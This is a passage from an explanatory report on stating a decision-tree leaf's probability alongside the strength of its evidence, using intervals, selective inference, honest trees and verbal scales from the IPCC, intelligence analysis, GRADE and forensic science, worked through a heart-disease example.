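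As risks of heart disease, the intervals are 3% to 31% for the small leaf and 9% to 12% for the large one. The average risk is 10%, so a patient in the small leaf could have anywhere from about a third of the average risk to about three times the average. The data leave little doubt that a patient in the large leaf has roughly average risk.

### Significant compared with what?

A p-value requires a null hypothesis, and several are reasonable for a leaf. The table gives the probability of seeing at least as many healthy people as the leaf contained if the true rate were 50%, 85% or 90%.

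| Assumed true rate | Small leaf (17 of 19) | Large leaf (1,359 of 1,519) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0004 | Practically 0 |
| 85% | 0.44 | Less than 0.000001 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The first figure is easy to check by hand. If each of 19 people had an even chance of staying healthy, there would be 2¹⁹, or 524,288, equally likely patterns of outcomes. In 171 of them exactly 17 people stay healthy, in 19 exactly 18 do, and in one all 19 do. That makes 191 patterns, and 191/524,288 is about 0.0004.

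The 19 records in the small leaf give a highly significant result when the test is whether more than 50% of the people in it stay healthy, but a result far from significant when the test is whether they do better than everyone else. Patients therefore can't interpret "statistically significant" unless the developer names the comparison, especially since the 50% test is very easy to pass when 90% of all people stay healthy.

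More records don't necessarily lead to a smaller p-value. The large leaf has 80 times as many records as the small one, but its difference from the 90% base rate is no more significant, because people in it seem to be about average. The extra records do practically rule out a rate as low as 85%, which the small leaf has too few records to do.

The prediction was wrong for two of the 19 people in the leaf, which is more than one in ten, so 0.0004 does not mean that the prediction has four chances in 10,000 of being wrong.

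### Why training frequencies flatter the tree

All these calculations treat the leaf as a group that somebody picked before seeing who fell ill. CART does the opposite. If a question divides N people into groups of a and b, the fall in the Gini index is

- 2 × (a/N) × (b/N) × (difference between the two groups' frequencies)².

CART scores each candidate question and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours groups whose outcomes differ as much as possible. Some of that difference will be real and some will be luck, and both raise the score.

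The algorithm can try a very large number of questions. A formula in *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes* (Nakamura, 2026) gives 3,610 possible first questions for a dataset with 400 records and ten numerical features, even if each resulting group must have at least 20 records. Many of these questions produce almost the same groups, so there are fewer than 3,610 independent chances for a question to look good by luck. Even so, the chosen question will tend to look better than it is.

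Testing many leaves adds to the problem. Suppose everybody had a 10% risk, whatever their features. The chance of finding no cases would be 13.5% for one group of 19 people, but about 69% for at least one of eight such groups. A person placed in that leaf would read that nobody like them got heart disease, despite having a 10% risk.

In *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of the statistics of this problem, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured its effect on simulated data with numerical outcomes. They fitted trees and computed ordinary 90% intervals for the average outcome in a region of the tree. When the features had no real effect, only 36% of the intervals contained the true average. With a medium effect 89% did, and with a strong effect 91%. The training records are therefore most misleading when the features have little real effect, because the search can pick out a strong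 real pattern without much help from chance.

The problem also tends to be worse further down the tree. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) simulated datasets of 200 records and computed ordinary 95% intervals. These contained the true average for 89% of the regions created by the first question, 65% of those created at the second level, and 71% of those created at the third.

This suggests that the man's leaf is fairly reliable. He reaches it after two questions about age, which is strongly related to heart disease. The woman reaches hers after further questions about cholesterol and alcohol, and it holds only 19 records. Her interval of 69% to 97% is probably too narrow and may be centred too high, but those records can't show by how much.

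### Counting again with fresh records

The most direct remedy is to recount the outcomes in each leaf using records that weren't used to grow the tree. Only about five of the Busselton tree's test records would reach the small leaf. If all five people stayed healthy, the frequency would be 100%, with a Wilson interval from 57% to 100%. That interval is even wider than before, but it doesn't depend on the search.

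An honest tree builds this into the training. Athey and Imbens, whom *Tree-Values* cites on splitting a sample, call a tree honest if one set of records chooses the questions and another supplies the estimates. The steps are simple:

1. Divide the training records at random into two halves.
2. Grow the tree on the first half.
3. Discard the first half's counts and run the second half through the finished tree.
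4. Print the frequencies and leaf sizes from the second half.

Ordinary testing uses fresh records only to check the tree's frequencies, so the tree keeps frequencies that make it look more accurate than it is. In an honest tree, the patient sees frequencies calculated from the fresh records.

Splitting the records leaves less data both for growing the tree and for estimating the frequencies in its leaves. If the small leaf survived in a tree grown on half the records, it would receive nine or ten of the others. If eight of nine people stayed healthy, the frequency would be 89%, much as before, but the interval would run from 57% to 98%, making it 41 points wide instead of 28. The leaf might well not survive, because a tree grown on fewer records captures fewer of the real differences. *Tree-Values* calls splitting unsatisfactory in many applied settings for this reason.

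In its simulations, intervals from split samples contained the true average about 92% of the time instead of 95%. Part of the shortfall arises because the researchers defined the true average over all the people in a region, including those used to grow the tree, while the intervals estimate the average for the second half only. The researchers also counted a region with no records from the second half as a miss. For a new patient, who belongs to neither half, the shortfall is not a serious objection to splitting.

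### Correcting for the search

Selective inference uses all the records both to grow the tree and to test the difference between two groups, and it corrects the test for CART's search for splits. It compares the observed difference only with chance differences that would have led CART to create the same two groups, whereas an ordinary test compares it with all the differences that chance could produce.

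Neufeld, Gao and Witten work this out by hypothetically moving the average outcomes of two neighbouring groups closer together or further apart, with everything else unchanged. They then determine at which differences CART would still produce those groups. In one of their examples, with 100 records, it would do so if the difference were between −19.8 and −1.8 or between 0.9 and 34.9. At a difference near zero, CART would have split the records differently. An ordinary test still includes those near-zero differences among the results chance could have produced, which makes the observed difference seem more unusual than it was.

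The selective intervals contained the true value 95% of the time at every level of the tree. But some were extremely wide, especially deep in the tree and where the real differences were small, because a slightly different dataset would have produced a different tree. The method also assumes normally distributed numerical outcomes, so it does not directly apply to a leaf where people either do or don't develop heart disease.

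Nakamura's method is for yes-or-no outcomes. It keeps the number of ill people in a group fixed and reassigns the illness among its members many times. It then discards every reassignment that would have made CART choose a different split, at that point or earlier on the path. The p-value depends on how extreme the real split is among the reassignments that remain. Listing them all would take too long, so the program starts from the real data and proposes 20,000 swaps per test, each between one ill person and one healthy person.

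The test rarely gives false alarms, but it often misses real differences. In one simulation with 400 records, two groups at the third level of the tree, averaging about 50 people each, had true risks of 10% and 50%. When the tree found the right part of the data, the test detected a difference in 51% to 71% of cases. Over all the simulated datasets, it did so in only 11% to 21%, because most of the trees did not find that part. The simulation required at least 20 records in every leaf, so it could not have produced the woman's leaf of 19.

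Nakamura's test can therefore support a claim that a question separates people with different risks, but it does not put an interval around the 89.5%. *Classification Trees with Valid Inference via the Exponential Mechanism* (Bakshi and Panigrahi, 2025) develops intervals for the frequencies in individual leaves. Its algorithm usually picks a good question but not always the best one. It chooses each question with probability proportional to e^(gain/ε), where the gain is the fall in the Gini index and ε controls how random the choice is. Because these probabilities are known, the algorithm can calculate how much the search has distorted each leaf's frequency.

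The test used 1,055 chemical compounds, some of which break down easily in the environment. The main alternative was splitting the data. Lower settings in the table mean less randomness.

| Method | Accuracy on test compounds | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CART | 83.3% | No valid interval |
| Splitting, 10% of records for intervals | 78.9% | 45 points |
| Splitting, 30% for intervals | 72.6% | 23 points |
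| Splitting, 50% for intervals | 77.0% | 18 points |
| Splitting, 70% for intervals | 71.0% | 12 points |
| Random choice, setting 0.001 | 83.3% | 59 points |
| Random choice, setting 0.1 | 81.4% | 21 points |
| Random choice, setting 0.5 | 80.4% | 15 points |
| Random choice, setting 1 | 77.3% | 15 points |

Bakshi and Panigrahi compare the random tree at 81.4% accuracy with the split sample at 78.9% and conclude that their intervals are less than half as long. The advantage depends on which rows are compared, since at about 77% accuracy the lengths are 15 and 18 points. The accuracies are also rough, because the test set had only about 317 compounds and each method ran on a single division of the data. That is probably why splitting did worse with 30% of records reserved than with 50%.

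The theory behind the intervals also may not apply well to a leaf in a medical tool with 19 records and a rate near 90%, because it assumes that every leaf gains records as the dataset grows and that no true rate is close to 0% or 100%. And if the tool uses random questions, two hospitals could train it on the same records and get different predictions for the same patient.

A developer could instead use a stricter threshold to account for the number of leaves. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. This accounts for testing eight leaves but not for searching through thousands of questions to find them. The correction can also fail when a result was selected by luck, which is when people most need it. *Inference conditional on selection* examines a simpler problem, in which the analyst picks the best of several candidates. There, 90% intervals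 with this correction contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won by luck.

Singling out the most impressive leaf of a finished tree further exaggerates that leaf's result. According to *Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances* (2026), reporting the leaf with the smallest p-value or the largest estimate requires an additional adjustment, even if the p-values already account for how the tree was grown. This matters more for a company that advertises its tool with its best leaf than for a patient, whose own features determine the leaf.

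### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps the tree unchanged and adjusts its probabilities to match the outcomes of fresh records. One common method, isotonic regression, assumes only that the leaves are in the right order. Suppose three leaves have training frequencies of 80%, 90% and 95%. Among fresh records, 78 of 100 people stay healthy in the first leaf, 88 of 100 in the second and 42 of 50, or 84%, in the third. The fresh frequencies of the last two leaves are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both a probability of 130/150, or about 87%.

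Recalibration helps small leaves by pooling their records with those of neighbouring leaves. But it uses only each leaf's frequency, so it would move the two invented leaves, both at 89.5%, to the same new figure, although luck has probably raised the small leaf's frequency more. A developer could separate the two by smoothing the frequencies before recalibrating. Zadrozny and Elkan recommended smoothing and curtailment for trees, but preferred a form of recalibration for the other type of classifier they tested.

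Recalibration also doesn't produce a range. It can make "89.5%" accurate on average across all the patients who see it, but it doesn't show how firm the figure is for any one leaf.

### P-values on questions and p-values on leaves

Some decision trees include p-values. In a conditional inference tree, the algorithm tests each feature in a group of records for an association with the outcome. It takes the feature with the smallest p-value, corrects that p-value for the number of features tested, and stops splitting the group if the result is above a threshold such as 0.05. Otherwise, it looks for the best place to divide the group on that feature. The p-values therefore apply to the splits, and the leaves have only frequencies.

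In *Combining Prediction and Interpretation in Decision Trees (PrInDT)*, Weihs and Buschfeld (2021) studied when children in Singapore and England leave out a subject pronoun, as in "Sometimes play some fun things". The children did this in 528 of 6,146 cases. The tree split first on which pronoun it was, with a p-value below 0.001. Yet every leaf predicted that the child would say the pronoun, so the tree was right 91.4% of the time but identified none of the omissions.

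Weihs and Buschfeld conclude that this tree is unsuitable for their purpose, but it may still be useful to a reader who sees the frequencies as well as the labels. In one leaf, the children left out the pronoun 20% of the time, more than twice the overall rate of 9%.

A statistically significant question can also lead to a leaf with an imprecise percentage. Suppose the small leaf's neighbour contained 600 people, of whom 300 stayed healthy. The difference between 89.5% and 50% would have a p-value below 0.001 despite the small leaf's few records, but the interval around the 89.5% would still run from 69% to 97%. A patient who saw the p-value printed above the leaf might easily mistake it for a measure of how reliable the 89.5% is.

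Different tests can give very different p-values for the same split in a tree. Neufeld, Gao and Witten re-analysed a study of how much people eat, and both types of tree first split people by whether their hunger score was below 1.8. The p-value for this split was below 0.001 in the conditional inference tree and 0.44 in the selective test. The conditional inference tree tests whether calorie intake rises or falls steadily with hunger, which it does. The selective test checks whether people on either side of 1.8 differ in average calorie intake, and the evidence for that is weak after accounting for the search for the cut-off.

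*AUTOLEX* (Chaudhary, Sheikh and colleagues, 2022) grows decision trees to find rules of grammar, such as when a Spanish adjective comes before its noun. It applies a chi-squared test to each leaf, with a threshold of 0.01. It labels each leaf that passes with the leaf's majority label and the rest "cannot decide". Linguists then see up to ten examples that follow each rule and up to ten that break it.

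This test is a sensible way to stop a program from making claims based on a handful of records, but its results depend heavily on the null hypothesis. The paper describes the test as a comparison with the "base distribution", while the calculation assumes that both word orders are equally common. In Spanish, the adjective follows the noun about 68% of the time. A leaf in which 68 of 100 adjectives follow the noun would therefore pass easily, with a p-value of about 0.0003, although it matches the language as a whole. A leaf with 50 of 100 would get "cannot decide", although its adjectives come first unusually often for Spanish.

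Both invented heart-disease leaves would pass this test and get the label "low risk". If the program compared them with the 90% base rate instead, both would fail, and the program would tell patients in both "cannot decide". That would make no sense for the large leaf, because its 1,519 records are enough to estimate the rate to within a few percentage points. Patients need to know whether a leaf failed because there is too little evidence or because its members are average.

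The test also uses the records that shaped the tree, so some accidental patterns will pass. One rule that Chaudhary and colleagues list as invalid placed the adjective after the noun when the noun was joined to another noun. The rule had passed the test, but a linguist recognised that it does not exist.

### What no count can show

The large leaf contains everybody outside the two oldest age bands, so its members vary widely. Suppose 98% of the younger half and 81% of the older half stay healthy. The average is still 89.5%, and the interval of 88% to 91% contains neither group's true rate. The 1,519 records establish the leaf's average very firmly, but they don't show that it applies to a man of 50. Another question about age might separate the two halves, but the leaves would be smaller.

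Readers also can't tell from the counts whether the world has changed since they were collected. The IVF tool whose users asked whether its predictions applied to them was trained on data from 113,873 women in the United Kingdom. With that many records, statistical intervals can be very narrow. But Sivaprasad and Reiter point out that the data are from 1999 to 2008 and that treatment has advanced since then. The model also doesn't include body mass index or smoking, both of which affect fertility.

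If treatment now works better, the tool's probabilities may be too low for today's patients, and adding more records from 2005 would make them look more certain without correcting them. Other researchers have since tested the model on more recent patients in another country. Only outcomes from recent patients can show whether an old leaf's probability still holds for the people assigned to it.

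## How can the strength of the evidence be stated beside the probability?

Sivaprasad and Reiter argue that an explanation should reflect both how well the model performs and how well supported the individual prediction is. They illustrate this with the leaf for the 50-year-old man, which has 1,519 records, and the leaf for the 70-year-old woman, which has 19. In an appendix, they propose a phrase selection rule that uses the accuracy of the whole tree and the p-value at the patient's leaf to choose which phrase to print.

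They adapted the phrases from a scale by the statistician David Spiegelhalter and added "possibly" for accuracy below 0.9. Their figure is a grid with accuracies from 0.7 to 1.0 on one axis and p-values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on the other. The table below reconstructs the grid on the assumption that the phrases get weaker as the p-value rises.

| Accuracy of the tree | P-value 0 to 0.1 | P-value 0.1 to 0.5 | P-value 0.5 to 1 |
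|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | Very likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

A developer would have to resolve some inconsistencies before using the rule. The text refers to accuracy, but the figure's axis is labelled "precision", which in machine learning usually means the share of cases given a label that actually belong to it. The caption names the Gini index, but the corresponding axis shows the p-value. With the invented counts, the Gini index is about 0.1 in both the man's leaf and the woman's, so a program written from the caption would treat the two alike. The paper's opening illustration also uses "very likely" for an accuracy of 0.85, but the appendix prescribes "possibly" for that value.

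### The rule applied to its own tree

The tree has five leaves and an accuracy of 0.92, so only the top row of the grid applies.

| Path | Leaf size | P-value | Phrase and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not 65–75, not 75–90 | 1,519 | 0.00 | Very likely low risk |
| 65–75, normal cholesterol ratio | 209 | 0.00 | Very likely low risk |
| 75–90 | 61 | 0.00 | Very likely low risk |
| 65–75, cholesterol ratio not normal, under 68.5 ml of alcohol | 19 | 0.03 | Very likely low risk |
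| 65–75, cholesterol ratio not normal, 68.5 ml or more | 15 | 1.00 | About as likely as not high risk |

The man and the woman get the same phrase, although the difference between them was the reason for combining two measures. They would get the same phrase however the grid is reconstructed, because 0.00 and 0.03 are both below the first cut-off of 0.1. All the low-risk leaves get the same phrase and the only high-risk leaf gets a different one, so the phrase adds nothing to the label.

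The phrase "about as likely as not" is also misleading for the high-risk leaf. If 8 of its 15 people fell ill (an invented count), their rate would be 53%, with a Wilson interval from 30% to 75%. Even the lower end is three times the average risk. A patient who hears this phrase might think that nobody knows whether to worry, when the records suggest good reason to. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use the phrase to express a lack of knowledge.

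Every patient's phrase also depends on the same accuracy figure, so ten more errors on the 456 test records would have pushed the tree's accuracy below 90% and changed every phrase to "possibly", including the man's. The test set is too small to establish firmly whether the tree's accuracy is above 90%, since the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 94%.

Neither measure is the patient's own probability. Two large leaves with risks of 2% and 9% could both have p-values near zero, and the rule would label both "very likely low risk". Reading a p-value of 0 as full confidence would also make the two predictions seem equally certain.

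Sivaprasad and Reiter called the rule a possible approach and had not tried it on patients or medical professionals. They planned to test explanations on users of an IVF prediction tool. Their follow-up with colleagues, *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025), evaluated the tool's existing screen, which shows a graph and a sentence with a percentage, so the rule remained untested. Among the 48 patients who left feedback on the tool, 22% had difficulty understanding their results, while none of the 14 healthcare professionals did.

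Eleven people with experience of IVF also answered comprehension questions about the graph. They scored 0.76 out of 1 on average but rated their own understanding at 0.86. Those who felt they understood more tended to trust the tool more (a correlation of 0.75) and to score slightly worse (−0.4), though with 11 people the second result could easily be chance. Developers testing a new phrase should therefore ask patients what they think their risk is, as well as whether the phrase is clear.

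### Doubt about a number and doubt about its source

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, about a fact or number, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it.

They illustrate this with a coin that somebody has flipped and covered. The probability of heads is one half, but the coin may be slightly unbalanced, so the half itself is a little uncertain. If a trickster supplied the coin, it might even have two heads. A narrow range around one half can express the possible imbalance, but the suspicion about the trickster is much harder to put into numbers.

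The woman's 5% is like the coin's probability of one half, and her interval of 1% to 25% is like the doubt about whether the coin is balanced. Whether decades-old records from one Australian district apply to her is more like the question about the trickster. Leaf size helps with the interval but doesn't show whether the records apply to her. Most official scales for the strength of evidence are meant to cover both kinds of doubt, so they are broader than anything a program can compute from a leaf.

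### Confidence in climate reports

IPCC authors have a confidence scale as well as a likelihood scale. They first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on these ratings. More evidence and agreement should increase confidence, but there is no formula, and Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to assign different levels to the same combination of ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings without a confidence level.

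The IPCC's 2013 report used both scales for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It rated warming of less than 1°C "extremely unlikely" with high confidence, and warming of more than 6°C "very unlikely" with medium confidence. The second statement combines a low probability with some doubt about the analysis behind it.

Most findings are given either a likelihood or a confidence level, not both. Authors should normally state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave out the confidence level. Only a reader who knows this rule can tell that "very unlikely" on its own implies good evidence. A heart-disease tool that followed the rule could tell the man that he is "very unlikely" to fall ill, but it would probably give the woman no likelihood term because the evidence about her is so limited. A patient would probably not guess that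 the term was missing because there were too few records.

The tool also could not easily rate agreement, because it uses a single tree trained on a single dataset. The developer would need to compare that tree with trees trained on data from other populations, or at least with other models, though models trained on the same Busselton records would share the same flaws.

Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence is not a probability and is distinct from "statistical confidence". The IPCC's previous scale did define confidence as a probability, with "very high confidence" meaning at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct and "very low confidence" meaning less than 1 in 10. Very low confidence that the woman would stay healthy therefore meant a more than 9 in 10 chance that she would fall ill, whereas on the current scale it means that the evidence is poor. The IPCC's *Comparison of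 AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) lists a better distinction between the confidence and probability scales as one goal of the revision.

Lay readers may well keep to the older meaning, because people normally speak that way. Someone with "little confidence" that a friend will turn up thinks the friend probably won't. "Low confidence that you will stay healthy" could therefore alarm the woman, although her best estimate is the same as the man's.

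Confidence levels can also be too vague to help. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises an IPCC summary for putting "high confidence" in brackets after general statements, where it seems to mean little more than "we think that". Janzwood found that IPCC authors nonetheless kept increasing their use of confidence terms in three special reports, while researchers still debated how the scales for evidence, confidence and likelihood relate to one another.

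It is sometimes reasonable for readers to merge the two quantities. If the evidence for a low risk is poor, it makes sense to move the estimate some way back towards the average. M-estimation, with ten imaginary records at the 10% base rate, does this for the leaves. It raises the woman's risk from 5.3% to 6.9% and leaves the man's at 5.0%. Moving much further than that is a mistake, for example treating "5%, low confidence" as a 50% risk.

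### Keeping the two apart in intelligence reports

American intelligence analysts also state confidence separately from likelihood. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the main joint assessments of the US agencies, uses three levels of confidence. High confidence generally means the information is high-quality or the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmented or poorly corroborated, or the sources have serious problems.

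ICD 203 forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, as in "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely." Some readers would take this to mean that an attack is likely, and others that the analysts don't know. Two sentences are clearer: "An attack is unlikely. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on a single source." This version also gives a reason, which readers need in order to decide how much the low confidence matters.

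Writers can also confuse probability with the strength of the evidence. Before confidence ratings were common, analysts faced with a difficult question often chose a weaker probability word instead of saying that their information was poor. A reader who saw "unlikely" where the evidence pointed to "very unlikely" would overestimate the probability and learn nothing about the sources. A program would mislead readers in the same way if it weakened the woman's phrase because her leaf is small.

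If the probability and the strength of the evidence are stated in separate sentences, someone can delete one of them. Van der Bles and colleagues describe the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The non-public assessments behind it contained warnings about the limits of the intelligence, but an official inquiry found that the published version had removed them or not made them clear enough. The inquiry found no deliberate distortion. Similarly, a doctor who reads out "your risk is about 5%" and skips the next line would leave the woman without knowing how strong the evidence is.

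For the heart-disease tool, the two sentences could be "You are very unlikely to develop heart disease. This estimate is uncertain because only 19 people in our data were similar to you." The man's second sentence would mention 1,519 similar people, without any special warning about uncertainty.

### "Probably reduces" and "may reduce"

Reviewers of medical research often use GRADE, a system for rating how certain the evidence about a treatment is. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise, only indirectly relevant or selectively published. The final level determines the verb:

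| Certainty of the evidence | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces heart attacks |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces heart attacks |
| Low | The drug may reduce heart attacks |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain |

In "probably reduces heart attacks slightly", "probably" gives the strength of the evidence and "slightly" gives the size of the effect. The phrase is short and sounds like ordinary English, unlike "very unlikely (medium confidence)".

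Using "probably" and "may" to state the strength of the evidence can confuse readers, because both are also probability words. A patient could think "the drug probably reduces heart attacks" means it has about a 70% chance of working for them, since that is roughly how people read "probable". The writer means that the average effect across patients is fairly well established. Even a drug that certainly reduces heart attacks may prevent only one for every 50 people who take it. Readers can also easily miss high certainty, because the only sign of it is that the sentence has no hedge.

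The pattern suits a leaf better if the sentence is about a group. The tool could show the man "people like you have a below-average risk of heart disease" and the woman "people like you may have a below-average risk", because his whole interval lies below the 10% base rate while hers extends to both sides of it. A developer could program that comparison directly, and "may" would then express uncertainty about the estimate instead of the illness. "You may develop heart disease" would be true of both people and would give the woman no information about the 19 records.

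GRADE's list of reasons for lowering certainty in evidence is also useful. A decision-tree leaf with few cases is an example of imprecision, and old records from another country are an example of indirectness.

### Strength of support in court

Forensic scientists have verbal scales for the strength of evidence alone. They start from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the findings would be under two competing accounts. The ratio is 2,000, for example, when fibres like those on a suspect's coat would be 2,000 times as probable if the suspect, rather than somebody else, had been at the scene. On a scale widely used in Europe, a ratio between 2 and 10 gives "weak support" to the first account, 10 to 100 "moderate support", 1,000 to 10,000 "strong support", and anything above a million "extremely strong support".

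Evidence can strongly support an account that is still improbable. Suppose that, before the fibres were found, the suspect was one of 10,000 people who were equally likely to have been there. A ratio of 2,000 raises the probability from 0.01% to about 17%. The expert leaves that calculation to the court, which has the other evidence. A juror who hears "strong support" as "he was probably there" has confused the strength of the evidence with the probability that he was there. A juror could also mistake "weak support" for the prosecution for a point in the defence's favour, although any ratio above 1 favours the prosecution.

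The same arithmetic distinguishes the two leaves. It gives the ratio of how probable the observed counts are if the true risk is 5% to how probable they are if it is the average 10%. For the man's leaf, with 76 cases among 1,519 people, the ratio is about 100 billion. For the woman's, with one case among 19, it is about 1.3, which is too low to count as "weak support". Unlike the rule in Sivaprasad and Reiter's appendix, this measure gives the two patients different phrases.

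The ratio is a poor choice for a patient's screen, however. It depends on which two risks the developer compares, and here the 5% came from the same records used to test it. "Extremely strong support for a risk of 5% over a risk of 10%" is also hard to follow. The ratio doesn't account for flaws in the data, so a contaminated DNA sample, an example of poor evidence from van der Bles and colleagues, can still produce an enormous ratio.

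### How people take "confident" and "significant"

In an experiment by Ülkümen and colleagues that Teigen describes, people cited their knowledge, memory or skill when explaining why they were a certain percentage "confident", but referred more to frequencies and other things outside their control when explaining why an outcome was a certain percentage "likely".

In a decision tree, the figure in "We are 95% confident that you are at low risk" comes from counting records, but it may sound like a measure of how well somebody knows the patient's case. Sivaprasad and Reiter's opening illustration puts "very likely", "accuracy of 0.85" and "95% confident" on the same screen. A patient could reasonably take all three as the chance of falling ill and wonder why they differ.

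"Statistically significant" causes a different problem, because "significant" ordinarily means important or large. The man's risk is significantly below average, but a sentence containing both "significant" and "risk" could easily frighten him. The woman could take "not statistically significant" to mean that her risk is negligible, when it means that 19 records are too few to distinguish her risk from the average.

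The IVF tool shows how this might affect a real patient. Its developers had data on endometriosis, a painful condition that can affect fertility, but left it out of the model because it was not a significant predictor of live birth. Patients don't see this on the screen. One patient with severe endometriosis assumed that her real chances were lower than the percentage shown. A clearer reply to her would explain that women with the condition did not have noticeably different results in the data, and say whether the data included many cases as severe as hers. Telling her only that "endometriosis is not significant" would sound as if her illness didn't matter.

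### Four ways to describe a leaf

The table shows how a heart-disease tool could describe the two leaves. The combined phrase is the narrowest IPCC term that covers the whole interval.

| Option | Man of 50 | Woman of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| One combined phrase | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Two phrases | Very unlikely. The evidence is strong. | Very unlikely. The evidence is weak. |
| Estimate and interval | About 5%, plausibly 4% to 6% | About 5%, plausibly 1% to 25% |
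| Estimate and count | About 5%, based on 1,519 similar people | About 5%, based on 19 similar people |

The combined phrase is the shortest, but readers cannot tell from it how high the probability is or how strong the evidence is. "Unlikely" might mean a well-established risk of 25% or a poorly established one of 5%. A patient might start treatment in the first case but ask for further tests in the second. Changing the cut-offs in a rule like Sivaprasad and Reiter's could give the man and the woman different phrases, but would not remove this ambiguity.

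An explanation can keep the probability and the strength of the evidence apart by using a separate phrase for each, in its own sentence. The developer still has to decide where "weak" ends and "strong" begins. This could depend on the width of the interval, or on whether both ends of the interval would lead to the same medical advice. A fixed leaf size would be a cruder boundary, because the number of records needed depends on the question. A few dozen may be enough to show that a risk is far above average, but not to separate 5% from 8%. The explanation also has to say what the "weak evidence" is about. Otherwise, the woman might think that there is weak evidence of heart disease in her own body.

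An interval is the most exact of the four. Partnership on AI's *Tools should produce confidence estimates for their predictions* requires error bars, confidence intervals or similar indications from risk assessment tools, such as those that estimate whether someone will reoffend. An interval also shows how far the risk could be above or below the estimate, which "weak evidence" does not. The woman's risk could be 20 points higher than the estimate but only about four points lower. The estimate should appear beside the range, because a reader who sees only "1% to 25%" may assume the risk is in the middle, at 13%, and think it is above average.

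Ranges can raise or lower trust. Teigen notes that people take plausible precision as a sign of expertise, so a patient might decide that a tool offering "1% to 25%" is incompetent. But Teigen also cites Budescu and Wallsten's principle that a forecast should be only as precise as its subject allows. A speaker who gives an exact figure for something nobody can calculate should lose credibility. Another experiment found that a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered people's trust in an estimate but not in its source. That might be the right result for the woman, who has good reason to trust her 5% less than the man trusts his.

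The number of similar cases takes the least statistical knowledge to understand. Most people can see why 1,519 similar cases are better than 19, and some of the IVF participants raised the idea unprompted. One said that complicated cases must be harder for such tools, with "perhaps less data in smaller pool". Only one participant brought up the model's accuracy unprompted, but when Sivaprasad and colleagues offered a list of questions, 8 of the 11 participants chose one about the model's performance or data, so patients may want this information without knowing how to ask for it.

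A count alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, though. Few patients would guess that a 5% risk estimated from 19 people has a range of 1% to 25%, or that with 200 people the range is still about 3% to 9%. It is also better to state the count separately from the risk. "One of 19 people like you" and "76 of 1,519 people like you" are hard to compare because their denominators differ. Writing "5%" followed by "based on 19 similar people" avoids this problem.

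These options can be combined, and different readers may need different amounts of detail. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) gives separate advice for entry, informed and technical levels of EFSA's audience. Hart, Maxim and colleagues based part of the guidance on judgement because they considered communicating uncertainty to non-scientists "still an under-researched field". A heart-disease tool could show everyone the estimate and the count, and offer the interval and the age of the data to those who want more. The count should not be behind a link, since most participants in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues ignored such aids.

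## How do explanation systems choose their phrases?

Looking up a probability on ICD 203's scale is about the simplest rule for choosing a phrase, since it needs only one number. Many explanations make a comparison, such as how much high cholesterol raises a patient's risk, and a rule for choosing those phrases needs two probabilities.

An early system, described in Elsaesser's *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (1987), filled templates with phrases describing how evidence changes a probability. Elsaesser considered these phrases more important than those for single probabilities, and kept separate lists for rises and falls. For single probabilities, the system allowed 11 phrases, five on each side of a midpoint, because of the limits of short-term memory.

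### How much is "a great deal more likely"?

Elsaesser and Henrion (1989), in *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, tried to find out which changes people describe with which phrases. They considered three models of where one phrase stops and the next begins. If p₁ is the old probability, p₂ the new one and c a constant, the boundary could be

- a fixed ratio: p₂ = c × p₁,
- a fixed difference: p₂ = p₁ + c,
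- a fixed odds ratio: p₂ / (1 − p₂) = c × p₁ / (1 − p₁).

The models disagree most near the ends of the scale, as three rises of four percentage points show.

| Rise | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 5.0 | 4 points | 5.2 |
| 50% to 54% | 1.08 | 4 points | 1.17 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.04 | 4 points | 5.2 |

Under the fixed-ratio model, only the first rise gets a strong phrase. Under the odds model, the first and last rises are equally large because a rise from 95% to 99% is also a fall from 5% to 1% in the chance of the opposite outcome. Under the fixed-difference model, all three rises get the same phrase.

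Nineteen technical staff at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, filled in questionnaires about 747 randomly chosen pairs of probabilities. In a typical question, new information had changed the probability of "Event A" from 5% to 1%, and the staff chose which of four phrases best described the change. The questionnaires used eight phrases: "a little", "somewhat", "quite a bit" and "a great deal", each followed by "more likely" or "less likely".

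The researchers plotted the pairs that people had described with either of two neighbouring phrases, and took the line that best separated them as the boundary between the phrases. The lines for increases were almost parallel, with slopes between 0.98 and 1.05, as the fixed-difference model predicts. A fixed ratio would produce lines that fan out from zero. The boundaries lay at rises of about 9, 18 and 32 points, so a rise from 40% to 45% is "a little more likely" and one from 40% to 80% is "a great deal more likely".

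Decreases followed much the same pattern, except that the boundary for "a great deal less likely" had a slope of only 0.55. A probability that started at 50% therefore had to fall by about 32 points for that phrase to apply, while one that started at 90% had to fall by about 50.

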